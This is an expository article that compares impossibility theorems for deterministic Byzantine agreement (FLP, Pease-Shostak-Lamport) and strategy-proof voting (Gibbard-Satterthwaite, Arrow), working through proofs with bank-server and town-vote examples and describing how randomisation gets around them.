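# Randomness in Byzantine Agreement and in Strategy-Proof Voting

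## What are distributed agreement and strategy-proof voting?

Distributed agreement is the problem of getting several computers to settle on one common value even if some of them fail. Strategy-proof voting is the problem of choosing one option from people's rankings so that nobody can gain by submitting a false ranking. Computer scientists took up agreement in the 1970s, when engineers began building flight-control systems from several processors. Voting belongs to social choice theory, the branch of economics and philosophy that studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In each field, a well-known theorem rules out any satisfactory procedure that leaves nothing to chance, and researchers have responded by adding randomness.

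### Agreement among computers

A distributed system is a collection of computers that coordinate on a shared task by exchanging messages. Each computer acts on what it has received so far, and none knows the state of the whole system. In *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, Lynch (2025) says this is why theorists can prove so many impossibility results about distributed systems, while comparable proofs about a single computer are very hard to find.

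Suppose three servers, A, B and C, each hold a copy of a bank's accounts. When a payment comes in, each server does its part of the processing, and then all three must either commit the payment (write it into the accounts) or abort it. A server that ran into trouble during processing will propose to abort. A must not commit while B aborts, because their copies would then differ on whether the money moved. This is a small case of the "transaction commit problem", which Fischer, Lynch and Paterson use to introduce their subject in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*. The problem is easy to solve if the servers and the network are perfectly reliable. Each server sends its proposal to the others, waits until it has all three, and applies the same rule to them as the other servers do.

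The general version has n processes, of which at most t are faulty. Each process starts with an input, here 1 for commit and 0 for abort, and at some point decides on 0 or 1, which it can never take back. This task is consensus. A protocol (the program that the processes run) solves it by meeting three requirements:

- Agreement: no two correct processes decide differently.
- Validity: if all inputs are v, the decision is v.
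- Termination: every correct process eventually decides.

Validity rules out a protocol that always aborts, which would satisfy the other two requirements. It is a weak requirement, because if A and B propose to commit and C proposes to abort, either decision is valid, although a real bank would probably want C's objection to stop the payment.

Faults come in two kinds. A process with a crash fault stops permanently and without notice. A process with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending different messages to different processes. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues, which describes the generals of a Byzantine army around a besieged city. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must all attack or all retreat, but some of them may be traitors. Consensus with Byzantine faults is called Byzantine agreement, and its validity condition concerns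 only the inputs of the correct processes. *Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus* (Wu, Yue and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to a NASA project for an ultra-reliable aircraft computer and describes protocols for it in today's financial systems, cloud services and blockchains.

One Byzantine server can defeat a simple majority vote. Suppose A proposes to commit, B proposes to abort, and C is Byzantine. C sends "commit" to A and "abort" to B. A counts a two-to-one majority for committing and B counts a two-to-one majority for aborting, so A commits and B aborts. Valerie King and Jared Saia use this failure in an article for Keidar's column *Byzantine Generals* (2010) to show that the problem is harder than it looks.

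Whether a cleverer protocol can do better depends on timing. In a synchronous system message delays have a known bound, so a server that stays silent past the bound has failed, and the others can act on that. Deterministic protocols for Byzantine agreement exist in this setting. According to Goldwasser, Sudan and Vaikuntanathan, in *Distributed Computing with Imperfect Randomness*, they take t + 1 rounds of messages and work as long as t is below n/3. (The bank would therefore need a fourth server to survive one Byzantine one.)

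In an asynchronous system, every message arrives eventually, but there is no bound on how long it takes. If A has heard from B but not from C, it cannot tell whether C has crashed or is running slowly. A may wait forever if it waits for C, but if it goes ahead, C may still be running and reach a different decision. Theorists model the worst case as an adversary, called the scheduler, who chooses the order in which processes act and messages arrive, and a protocol has to work against every scheduler.

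Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous system if even one process may crash, a result known as the FLP theorem. In a deterministic protocol, a process's state and the message it has just received determine what it does next. They issued the result as a technical report in September 1982, presented it at a conference in March 1983 and published it in a journal in 1985, so all three dates are cited.

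Fischer and colleagues assume that there are no Byzantine faults and that the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once. They also relax the requirements: only some process must eventually decide, and validity is replaced by the condition that both 0 and 1 be possible decisions. Even under these favorable conditions, they show that any protocol that satisfies agreement can be made to run forever without reaching a decision.

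### Choosing by ballot

Five residents of a town have to choose between a library, a park and a swimming pool. Their rankings are these:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | park | library | pool |
| Two | library | pool | park |
| One | pool | park | library |

A list of all voters' rankings is called a profile. The town's profile comes from *Rolling the Dice*, Brandt's (2017) survey of voting with lotteries, which labels the alternatives with letters. A voting rule assigns a winner to every possible profile. Suppose the town uses plurality rule, where the alternative with the most first places wins, and breaks ties alphabetically. The park and the library have two first places each and the pool has one, so the library wins.

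The library is the fifth voter's last choice of the three. If this voter had ranked the park first, the park would have won three to two, so the honest ballot gave this voter a worse result.

The literature calls such a move manipulation. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, a handbook chapter, explains that this is a technical term for strategically misreporting one's preferences. A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a result they prefer by reporting a false ranking. This is a very strict standard, because a rule fails it if even one voter in one profile could gain by lying, however rare the profile and however little the voter knows about the other ballots.

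Some rules are strategy-proof. Under a dictatorial rule, one fixed voter's top choice always wins, whatever the others report. The dictator has no reason to lie, and nobody else's ballot has any effect. A majority vote between two alternatives, with an odd number of voters, is also strategy-proof, since a false ballot can only help the alternative the voter likes less. With a third alternative, a voter may be able to do what the fifth resident could, and abandon a favourite that cannot win in order to keep out something worse.

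People usually want a voting rule to have three properties besides strategy-proofness. An anonymous rule treats all voters alike, so shuffling the ballots among them doesn't change the result. A neutral rule treats all alternatives alike. The town's rule is anonymous, but it isn't neutral because it breaks ties alphabetically, and the park would have won under the name "garden". A Pareto optimal rule never picks an alternative if every voter ranks the same other alternative above it. For example, if all five residents rank the library above the pool, the pool must lose.

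Anonymity and neutrality can conflict even with two voters and two alternatives, as Brandt points out. Suppose one voter prefers a to b, the other prefers b to a, and the rule elects a. If the names of the alternatives are swapped on both ballots, neutrality requires b to win. But the two ballots are the same as before, only cast by different voters, so anonymity requires a to win. No deterministic rule can therefore satisfy both conditions, but a coin toss between a and b does. Most elections treat this as a minor problem with ties and draw lots when one occurs.

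Under the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, every deterministic strategy-proof voting rule with at least three possible outcomes is dictatorial if voters may hold any ranking. The philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson had conjectured in 1961 that manipulation was unavoidable. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, proved the theorem independently. Gibbard's abstract limits the result to systems of voting "in which chance plays no role".

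### Procedures that use chance

In a randomised protocol, processes can flip coins and let the results influence what they do. Usually each process has its own coin, whose result other processes do not immediately see. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) calls this a "local coin". Some protocols instead use a common coin, a random bit that all correct processes see alike, at least with constant probability. The scheduler may have access to the results of past flips, but it cannot predict the next one.

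The agreement and validity requirements stay the same, but termination now has to hold "with probability 1", which is slightly weaker than a guarantee for every run. Suppose each round of a protocol ends in a decision with probability at least 1/2, whatever the scheduler does and whatever happened before. The chance that the protocol is still undecided after k rounds is then at most 1/2^k, which is less than one in a million after twenty rounds and approaches zero as k grows. The system's rules still allow a run in which every flip goes wrong forever, but all such runs together have probability 0.

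A randomised protocol for asynchronous consensus cannot terminate in every run. *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* (Aspnes, 2018) gives a short argument for this. If such a protocol existed, replacing its coin flips with a fixed sequence of results would produce a deterministic protocol that always terminates, which the FLP theorem rules out. Infinite runs therefore remain possible, and randomness only makes their probability negligible.

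Relaxing agreement in the same way would achieve nothing. If two processes ever decide differently, they do so after finitely many steps and hence finitely many coin flips. Every finite sequence of fair flips has positive probability, so a protocol that avoids disagreement with probability 1 avoids it in every run, as Aspnes observes. The same is true of validity. With this type of randomised protocol, the servers never contradict each other, although how long they take to decide is uncertain.

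In voting, the counterpart of a randomised protocol is a decision scheme, a voting rule that outputs a lottery, which assigns a probability to each alternative. Random dictatorship is the decision scheme that draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice. It would give the park and the library probability 2/5 each and the pool 1/5. Pareto optimality extends to decision schemes by requiring probability 0 for any alternative that all voters rank below the same other alternative.

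Strategy-proofness takes more care, because a ranking of alternatives does not settle how a voter ranks lotteries. The fifth resident likes the pool best, then the park, then the library. Would this person rather have the park for certain, or an even chance of pool or library? It depends on how good a second-best the park is. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, handles this with utilities, numbers that measure how much a voter likes each alternative. If U(x) is the voter's utility for alternative x and p(x) is its probability under the lottery p, the lottery is worth the expected utility

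U(p) = Σ U(x) p(x),

the sum running over all alternatives. Give the pool utility 1 and the library 0. The even lottery is then worth 1/2, and the resident prefers the certain park exactly if its utility is above 1/2. Gibbard counts a decision scheme as strategy-proof only if no false ranking ever raises a voter's expected utility, for any assignment of utilities that fits the voter's true ranking. Brandt considers this a rather strong notion, since a scheme can fail on account of some contrived set of utilities that hardly anyone has. It does have the advantage that the organisers of the vote need to know nothing about utilities.

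### The claimed parallel

The two theorems suggest a common pattern in which no deterministic procedure can meet a set of modest-looking requirements, but a procedure that uses chance can. Goldwasser and colleagues call the case for randomness in distributed computing "unambiguous", in contrast to ordinary algorithm design, where it is unclear whether coin flips are ever strictly necessary. According to *Odontoceti* (2025), a paper on a protocol of that name, many asynchronous consensus protocols now rely mainly on randomness to terminate. In voting, Brandt writes that randomisation allows one to circumvent the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem.

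Wu and colleagues report that designers of agreement protocols more often get around the FLP theorem by making assumptions about message delays, without using randomness. In voting, Gibbard lists three strategy-proof decision schemes in his 1977 paper, including random dictatorship, and calls all three "unattractive".

Byzantine agreement and strategy-proof voting share a vocabulary. King and Saia introduce Byzantine agreement as an election in which n players each vote for one of two choices and want to find out which wins, but there is nobody they all trust to count the votes. The comparison is apt, though the two fields address different problems. Voting theory assumes an honest count and studies whether voters have reason to misreport their preferences. In Byzantine agreement, a faulty player may report any input, and the difficulty is counting the votes without a trusted counter.

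The participants also differ in what they can do and why. A Byzantine process can behave in any way, and a protocol must work whatever it sends. It has no preferences over the outcomes in the theory, so changing the incentives would have no effect on server C. A strategic voter can only submit a ranking, and submits a false one only when the voter prefers the result. If the town adopted a rule under which the fifth resident could gain nothing by putting the park first, the resident would have no reason to do so.

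## Why can no deterministic protocol guarantee agreement when messages may be delayed?

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's theorem grew out of work on the synchronous case. In the late 1970s, Fischer and Lynch read Leslie Lamport's papers to prepare for his visit to Georgia Tech. One was an unpublished manuscript called "The Albanian Generals Problem", an early name for the Byzantine generals problem. Lynch recalls noticing that every protocol in the papers took exactly t + 1 rounds to tolerate t faulty processes. She and Fischer tried to find a faster one and failed, and just before Lamport arrived they proved that none exists.

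The next question was what happens when delays have no bound. Fischer had met the same question through databases, after Butler Lampson suggested it to him at Xerox PARC. In the summer of 1982 he and Lynch, later joined by Paterson, looked for both a protocol and a proof that none exists. Lynch had some reason to expect a protocol, because synchronous methods had carried over to asynchronous systems without much trouble in a related problem, where processes need to agree only approximately on a number. The impossibility proof they found is elementary, but some leading researchers had to go over it several times before they believed it. Database designers were arguing informally at the time that their commit protocols worked, and the theorem seemed to imply that they were wrong.

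### Configurations

The proof is by contradiction. It assumes that some deterministic protocol satisfies agreement, validity and termination in every asynchronous run with at most one crash, then constructs such a run in which the protocol never decides.

A configuration consists of the internal state of every process and all pending messages, meaning those sent but not yet received. Each time the scheduler picks a pending message and delivers it, the recipient updates its state and may send messages of its own, which produces a new configuration. Roughgarden (2021), in *The Asynchronous Model and the FLP Impossibility Theorem*, also lets processes send themselves empty messages, so that a process can act even if it has heard nothing from the others. Since the protocol is deterministic, the current configuration and the scheduler's choice of message determine the next configuration.

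In some configurations, which Fischer and colleagues call bivalent, the scheduler can still bring about either decision. If only one decision is still reachable, the configuration is univalent, either 0-valent or 1-valent according to that decision. Whether a configuration is univalent depends on all the possible futures of the system, which the processes can't observe directly. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on consensus research, points out that a configuration may already be univalent without any process knowing it.

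Every configuration reachable from a 0-valent configuration is also 0-valent, because any decision reachable later is already reachable now. No process can have decided in a bivalent configuration. If one had decided 0, it could not change its decision, and agreement would rule out 1. So the protocol never terminates if the scheduler can keep the system bivalent forever. This is difficult because the scheduler must do it in a fair run, one in which every message to a working process eventually arrives.

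### A bivalent start

We can write the three bank servers' inputs in the order A, B, C, with 1 for commit and 0 for abort. Four possible starts are 111, 011, 001 and 000, each differing from the next in one server's input. Validity implies that 111 is 1-valent and 000 is 0-valent.

Suppose none of the four is bivalent. Then two neighbours must have different valencies. Say 011 is 1-valent and 001 is 0-valent. These two differ only in B's input.

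Now suppose B crashes before it does anything. The protocol has to terminate despite one crash, so A and C must reach a decision without B. B's input never reaches them, so if the scheduler delivers their messages in the same order, they behave identically from 011 and from 001. If they decide 0, then 0 is reachable from 011, so 011 isn't 1-valent. If they decide 1, then 001 isn't 0-valent. Either way there is a contradiction, so at least one start must be bivalent. The argument is the same wherever the switch occurs, and for n processes the row has n + 1 starts.

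The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' lecture notes *Impossibility of Consensus* point out that this argument doesn't use up the one permitted fault. B's crash only serves to show that a bivalent start exists, and all three servers are running in that start. From there, the same three proposals can end in a commit or an abort depending on the order in which messages arrive.

The proof uses validity only to show that one starting state leads to 1 and another leads to 0. *On the Decidability of Distributed Tasks with Output Sets under Asynchrony* (2026) derives the FLP theorem from a general result that doesn't refer to inputs. That result requires only that each run produces a single output value and that at least two runs produce different ones.

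### Keeping the outcome open

Roughgarden observes that the scheduler could trivially preserve bivalence by delivering only empty messages, but that run wouldn't be fair. The proof therefore needs the stronger claim that, for any bivalent configuration X and any pending message m, the scheduler can deliver m, perhaps after other messages, and still end up in a bivalent configuration.

Suppose this is false for some X and m. In every configuration that the scheduler can reach from X while holding m back, including X itself, m is still pending, and by assumption delivering it would produce a univalent configuration. We can label each of these configurations 0 or 1 according to the decision that delivering m would make inevitable.

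Both labels must occur. Since X is bivalent, some run from X ends with a decision of 0. If the scheduler delivers m during that run, the configuration just before the delivery has label 0, because 0 is still reachable afterwards. If it doesn't, the run's last configuration has label 0, because delivering m can't undo the decision. The same reasoning gives a configuration with label 1.

X has one of the two labels, say 0. On the way from X to some configuration with label 1, the label must change at a single step. There is therefore a configuration Y with label 0 in which the delivery of some other message, m′, leads to a configuration with label 1. The outcome now hangs on the order of two messages:

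| Deliveries from Y | Resulting configuration |
|---|---|
| m | 0-valent |
| m′, then m | 1-valent |

Suppose that m is addressed to server A and m′ to server B. Each server's response depends only on its own state and the message it receives, and neither delivery changes the other server's state or removes the other message. The two events therefore commute, meaning that delivering m and then m′ leads to the same configuration as delivering m′ and then m. But the first order leads to a 0-valent configuration, because the system was 0-valent as soon as m arrived, and the second leads to a 1-valent one, which is a contradiction because no configuration can be both.

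If both messages are instead addressed to A, their order may matter, since A might, for example, adopt whichever proposal it receives first. The proof then uses the possibility of a crash again. Suppose A takes no steps from Y onwards. B and C cannot tell whether A has crashed, so they must be able to decide without it. After finitely many steps they reach a configuration Z in which at least one of them has decided.

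But A was only slow, and m and m′ are still in transit to it. If A now receives m, the result is the same as if A had received m in Y and B and C had taken their steps afterwards, because B and C took those steps without any contact with A. The result is therefore 0-valent. If A instead receives m′ and then m, the result is 1-valent by the same reasoning. Both decisions are therefore reachable from Z, which is impossible because a server has already decided there, so the claim holds.

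### A run without a decision

The scheduler can now construct the endless run. It starts from a bivalent configuration and delivers the oldest pending message in the way just described, possibly after some others, so that the system stays bivalent. It repeats this step forever, each time with whichever message is then the oldest. A message with k older ones ahead of it arrives within k + 1 steps, so the run is fair. Every configuration along the way is bivalent, so no process ever decides. This contradicts the proof's assumption that the protocol terminates.

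No process crashes in this run, and all messages arrive. The protocol still fails because it has to allow for a crash. If A, B and C were guaranteed to stay up, each could wait for all three proposals. A protocol that tolerates a crash must at some point be able to proceed without A, and the scheduler exploits this by slowing A at the moments when a delay prevents agreement.

A computer has also checked a later version of the proof, by Hagen Völzer. In *A constructive proof for FLP*, Bisping, Brodmann and colleagues (2026) formalised this version in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, filled in steps that Völzer's paper had left out, and proved that the endless run is fair.

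### What remains possible

The theorem proves that every protocol of this kind has at least one bad run, but it doesn't give the probability of that run. The scheduler in the proof must pick messages with complete knowledge of the system, and delays in an ordinary network don't arise that way. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* says the chance of an endless run can be made arbitrarily small, but gives no calculation. That chance would depend on what causes the delays. Roughgarden mentions denial-of-service attacks as one cause, and an attacker may well be trying to stop the protocol. He regards the asynchronous model as a way to avoid assumptions about the network, not as a realistic description of the internet.

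A protocol can also satisfy agreement and validity in every run and terminate in most of them. Roughgarden puts Tendermint, a blockchain protocol, in this category because it preserves consistency during an attack on the network, though transactions may stop going through. Fischer and colleagues similarly observed that the commit protocols of their day all seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", a period in which the delay of one process could hold up all the others. Their theorem implies that every commit protocol has such a window in an asynchronous system.

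The timing of crashes also matters. The FLP paper gives a deterministic asynchronous protocol that works if a strict majority of processes are alive at the start and none of them crashes later. With five processes, each live one announces itself and waits until it has heard from two others. It then sends everyone its input and the names of those two, and waits for the same information from them, from the processes they heard from, and so on. The lists allow all live processes to identify the same core group of at least three, and they decide by applying a fixed rule to that group's inputs. A process that was dead from the start sends no messages, so it appears on no list and nobody waits for it. If a member of the core group crashed partway through, however, the others could wait forever.

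Fischer and colleagues close by suggesting two approaches. One is to assume more about timing, which led to models of partial synchrony. The other is to require termination only with probability 1, as in Michael Ben-Or's 1983 coin-flipping protocol.

### The synchronous case

The argument about Z fails in a synchronous system. If A stays silent past the bound on delays, the scheduler can't have A resume later with two messages still undelivered.

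For crash faults, a simple protocol is then enough. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* describes one called flooding. In every round, each process sends all the inputs it knows, labeled with their owners' names, to every other process. After t + 1 rounds, it applies a fixed rule to the inputs it has collected, such as taking the input of the lowest-numbered process. At most t processes crash, so at least one round is free of crashes. In that round, all the surviving processes exchange everything they know, and from then on their collections are identical.

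Byzantine faults require more processes. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) showed that the synchronous problem is solvable if and only if n is at least 3t + 1. With four servers and one possible traitor, their method takes two rounds. Each server first sends its proposal to the others, then reports to each of them what it received from the rest. Server A now has three reports of D's proposal, one from D and one each through B and C. It records the majority value, or a default if there isn't one.

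If D is correct, at most one of the three reports is false, and A records the right value. If D is Byzantine, it may have sent A, B and C different values, but those three are correct and forward what they received. They all have the same three reports, so they record the same value for D. Every correct server thus has the same list of four proposals and can take the majority, aborting in a tie. If all the correct servers made the same proposal, it appears at least three times and is chosen.

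This fails with only three servers. If C again gives A and B different answers, B's report leaves A with two conflicting accounts of C's proposal, and A can't tell whether B or C is lying. Pease and colleagues prove that no number of further rounds helps. According to a note accompanying *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, people had generally assumed until then that three processors were enough to tolerate one fault.

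With digital signatures, B can no longer alter C's message without being caught. Roughgarden notes that synchronous Byzantine agreement is then possible whenever t is below n/2. Signatures make no difference to the FLP theorem, because the only fault it allows is a crash.

The general protocol of Pease and colleagues takes t + 1 rounds, as flooding does. A bivalence argument shows why no deterministic protocol can always finish in fewer rounds, even if processes only crash. The textbook chapter *Valency Arguments* gives such a proof, by Marcos Aguilera and Sam Toueg, for systems with at least t + 2 processes. The proof again starts from a bivalent configuration, but an adversary now keeps the outcome open by crashing at most one process per round, partway through sending its messages.

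Suppose A crashes in the middle of a round, and the decision depends on whether A's last message reached B. If B crashes at the start of the next round, before telling anyone, the surviving processes can't distinguish the two cases and must decide the same way in both. The decision therefore can't have depended on that message alone, so the adversary always has some move that leaves the system bivalent. The adversary can repeat this through round t − 1, and one more crash prevents the processes from always deciding in round t.

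In a synchronous system, the adversary has to crash processes gradually, as Decentralized Thoughts points out, and it can crash at most t of them. In an asynchronous system, it only needs to delay one process in each round, so it "never runs out of processes" (*Valency Arguments*).

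## Why does every deterministic strategy-proof rule with three outcomes have a dictator?

Under plurality rule, the town's fifth resident could change the winner from the library to the park by ranking the park first. Unlike plurality rule, which ignores everything below first place, the Borda count uses the whole ballot. With three alternatives, it gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third.

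On the town's original ballots the library gets 6 points, the park 5 and the pool 4. If the fifth resident puts the park first, the park only draws level with the library, which wins the alphabetical tie-break. The old trick fails, but the Borda count is open to a different one. Suppose the residents had these preferences instead:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
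| Three | park | library | pool |
| Two | library | park | pool |

The park wins by 8 points to 7. One of the two library supporters now submits a false ballot that ranks the park last, below the pool:

| | Library | Park | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ballots | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| One false ballot | 7 | 7 | 1 |

The library wins the tie. Plurality rule would have been safe from manipulation here, because the park has three first-place votes and neither library supporter can change that alone.

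Copeland's rule compares every pair of alternatives by majority and elects the one that wins the most comparisons. Nath shows in *Game Theory and Algorithmic Mechanism Design* how one of three voters can manipulate it. In the town's terms, the voters' rankings are library-park-pool, park-pool-library and pool-library-park. Each alternative wins one comparison, so the library wins on the tie-break. The second voter, who likes the library least, can submit pool-park-library instead. The pool then beats both others and wins.

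A voter can't gain by lying under majority rule between two alternatives, because a lie can only help the one the voter likes less. This remains true if one of the two needs a two-thirds majority to win. The town could keep the pool on the ballot but ignore it, and hold a majority vote between the library and the park. *Mechanism Design* lists this as one of the two obvious ways to make a rule strategy-proof. The other is to follow a single voter's preferences. The number of alternatives that can win is therefore what matters. With three possible winners, where a voter ranks one can affect the contest between the other two, as the pool's ranking did in the Borda example.

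### The exact statement

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem concerns rules that take a ranking without ties from each of finitely many voters and return one winner. The rule must return a winner for every profile of such rankings. An alternative is a possible outcome if it wins in at least one profile. If the rule is strategy-proof and has at least three possible outcomes, there is one voter whose favourite among them wins in every profile.

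The proof uses the fact that, under a strategy-proof rule, one voter can change the winner from x to y only by switching from a ballot that ranks x above y to one that ranks y above x. If the old ballot had ranked y above x, a voter with that true ranking would gain by submitting the new ballot. If the new ballot ranked x above y, a voter with that true ranking would gain by submitting the old one.

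Moving an alternative that can never win therefore has no effect, so the proof can ignore such alternatives. A strategy-proof rule is also monotonic, meaning that if x wins and some voters then change their ballots without moving anything from below x to above it, x still wins. We can make these changes one ballot at a time. Each change could replace x as the winner only with an alternative that it moved from below x to above it, and there are none.

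Plurality rule fails this test on the town's original ballots. When the fifth resident swaps the pool and the park, the library stops winning, even though it stays last on that ballot and nothing overtakes it. Muller and Satterthwaite proved the converse in 1977, as Zorin-Kranich notes in *Dictatorship theorems* (2015), so monotonicity and strategy-proofness are equivalent for strict rankings.

Monotonicity in turn implies Pareto optimality among the possible outcomes. Suppose every voter ranks the library above the pool, but the pool wins. If we move the library to first place and the pool to second on every ballot, the pool still wins, because only the library is above it, and the library already was. But the library is also a possible outcome, so it wins in some profile. If we change that profile to the same new ballots, the library still wins, because it is first on every ballot and nothing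 has overtaken it. The library and the pool would then both win on the same ballots, which contradicts the rule choosing a single winner.

### The pivotal voter

The rest of the proof follows *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001), as presented in *Social aggregators* (Eliaz, 2004). It builds on the economist John Geanakoplos's idea of locating a dictator by starting from identical ballots and changing them step by step.

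We start with any strategy-proof rule for the five residents under which the library, the park and the pool can each win. If all five rank the pool first, the library second and the park third, the pool wins by Pareto optimality. We then move the park to the top of one ballot at a time, from resident 1 to resident 5. Once everyone ranks the park first, the park must win. Only the park has overtaken the pool, so the winner must change directly from the pool to the park when we change the ballot of some resident, called the pivotal voter.

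Suppose it is resident 3. We can move the park up this resident's ballot one place at a time, and the pool keeps winning until the park passes it. Just before and just after that moment, the ballots are these:

| Residents 1 and 2 | Resident 3 | Residents 4 and 5 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| park, pool, library | pool, park, library | pool, library, park | pool |
| park, pool, library | park, pool, library | pool, library, park | park |

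Resident 3 would also be pivotal in a majority vote between the pool and the park if the others were split two against two, so being pivotal is not in itself undemocratic. The third alternative makes it possible to show that resident 3 prevails even when the others are not split.

Start from the ballots on which the park wins, and let the other four residents swap the pool and the library. Nothing overtakes the park, so it still wins. Then let resident 3 move the pool back above the park. The winner is now either the pool or the park. If it were the park, the other four could undo their swaps without anything overtaking the park, and it would go on winning. But that would restore the ballots in the table's first row, where the pool wins. So the pool must win here too:

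| Residents 1 and 2 | Resident 3 | Residents 4 and 5 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| park, library, pool | pool, park, library | library, pool, park | pool |

These are the town's original ballots, except that the pool's only supporter is now listed third. Plurality rule and the Borda count both elect the library on these ballots. A strategy-proof rule with this pivotal voter must elect the pool, even though four of the five residents prefer the library to the pool.

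Next, residents 1, 2 and 3 each move the library above the park. The pool stays last on the ballots of residents 1 and 2 and first on resident 3's, so nothing overtakes it and it still wins. Finally, residents 4 and 5 move the park above the pool, one after the other. This could only change the winner to the park. But every resident now ranks the library above the park, so the park can't win, and the pool remains the winner:

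| Residents 1 and 2 | Resident 3 | Residents 4 and 5 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| library, park, pool | pool, library, park | library, park, pool | pool |

Four residents rank the library first and the pool last, but the pool still wins. Because the pool is already last on those four ballots, changing them cannot rank it any lower. By monotonicity, the pool wins whenever resident 3 ranks it first.

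The same argument works for the library and the park, so for each alternative there is a resident who can impose it by ranking it first. This must be the same resident for all three. If resident 3 could impose the pool and resident 5 the library, there would be two winners whenever each ranked their own alternative first. Resident 3 is therefore a dictator. Eliaz gives this argument for any larger number of alternatives, and the pivotal voter can be anywhere in the list.

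*Lecture 2* (Demuynck, 2026) follows a different proof, by Arunava Sen, that settles the case of two voters and then extends the result to more. To get from three voters to two, it treats voters 1 and 2 as a pair who always submit the same ballot, which turns the original rule into a two-voter rule. The pair can't gain by lying together, because they could switch to the false ballot one after the other, and strategy-proofness ensures that neither switch improves the result by their shared true ranking. The two-voter rule is therefore strategy-proof and has a dictator. If the dictator is voter 3, this voter is also the dictator of the original rule. If it is the pair, a further argument shows that one of its two members is the dictator.

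### Arrow's theorem

An older theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, also ends with a dictator. It concerns rules that turn the voters' rankings into a complete social ranking, with no ballot off limits. Arrow's theorem imposes two conditions on them:

- Unanimity: if every voter ranks x above y, the social ranking has x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y.

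With at least three alternatives, the only rules that satisfy both conditions are those that always copy one fixed voter's ranking.

Majority votes between pairs need not produce a ranking, although they seem to meet the conditions. On the town's original ballots, the park beats the library by three to two, the library beats the pool by four to one, and the pool beats the park by three to two. The Borda count does produce a ranking (with a rule for ties), but it violates independence. In the earlier example, the false ballot moved the park below the pool and left the library above the park. No voter changed their order of the library and the park, but the social order of the two changed. This failure of independence also made lying worthwhile.

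Arrow's conditions compare the social rankings that a rule assigns to different profiles. They don't involve lying, and they would make sense even if the rule's designer knew every voter's true preferences. *Recitation 1 Notes* (Gitmez, 2017) names this as one of the two main differences between Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. The other is that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that choose only a winner, not a full ranking. A town that needs one building might hope to escape Arrow's result by choosing only a winner, but then the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies.

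Reny's proof covers both theorems, and we can illustrate this with the town's ballots. Under a rule that meets Arrow's conditions, we again raise the park ballot by ballot until it passes the pool in the social ranking. Suppose this happens when we change resident 3's ballot. Just before that change, the pool is still above the park. The town's original ballots, with the pool's supporter listed third, order the pool and the park in the same way, so by independence the pool is above the park in the town's social ranking too. Just after the change, the park is above the pool, and the pool is above the library by unanimity, so the park is above the library. The original ballots order the park and the library as the ballots do at that point, so by independence the park is above the library in the town's ranking too. The town's ranking is therefore pool, park, library, which is exactly resident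 3's ballot. Further steps extend this result to all profiles.

Eliaz identifies a condition common to both proofs, called preference reversal. Under this condition, if the social relation between x and y reverses from one profile to another, at least one voter must have reversed x and y in the same direction. Preference reversal follows from monotonicity for rules that pick one winner, and from Arrow's two conditions for rules that produce a ranking. Eliaz proves that preference reversal and Pareto optimality imply a dictator, so both theorems are special cases of this result. Barberà, Moreno and Nicolò, in *Weak pairwise justifiability as a common root...*, derive both theorems from another principle, which also works when voters may be indifferent between alternatives.

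The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem also follows directly from Arrow's theorem, which is how its discoverers proved it. Zorin-Kranich's version turns a strategy-proof voting rule into a ranking rule. The winner is ranked first, then moved to the bottom of every ballot, and the voting rule is applied again to find second place, and so on. Because the voting rule is Pareto optimal and monotonic, the ranking rule satisfies unanimity and independence, respectively. Arrow's theorem then implies that the ranking rule has a dictator, whose favourite always ranks first and so always wins the original vote. In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow (2009) checked proofs of both theorems by computer, again deriving Gibbard-Satterthwaite from Arrow, and discussed gaps in the published literature.

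### Procedures without rankings

A town could try to avoid the theorem by not asking for rankings. Under approval voting, each resident approves as many alternatives as they like, and the one with the most approvals wins. Consider a resident who prefers the pool to the park and the park to the library, and who is sure to approve the pool. Whether to approve the park as well depends on the other four:

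| Approvals from the other four | If the resident approves only the pool | If the resident approves the pool and the park |
|---|---|---|
| Park 2, pool 2, library 0 | pool wins, 3 to 2 | park wins the tie-break at 3 |
| Library 2, park 2, pool 0 | library wins the tie-break at 2 | park wins, 3 to 2 |

Neither ballot misstates the resident's ranking, so it is hard to call either a lie. But the resident still has to guess what the others will do.

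Gibbard's 1973 theorem covers this case and many others. It applies to game forms, which Gibbard defined as "any scheme which makes an outcome depend on individual actions" (quoted in Vlek, *Allan Gibbard*). The actions, called strategies, could be approvals, scores out of ten or complete plans for several rounds of negotiation. A game form is a game without the players' preferences (Miller 2007, *Power in Game Forms*). It is straightforward if every player, whatever their preferences, has a dominant strategy, one that serves them at least as well as any other no matter what the rest do. Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator, a player who can force any of those outcomes.

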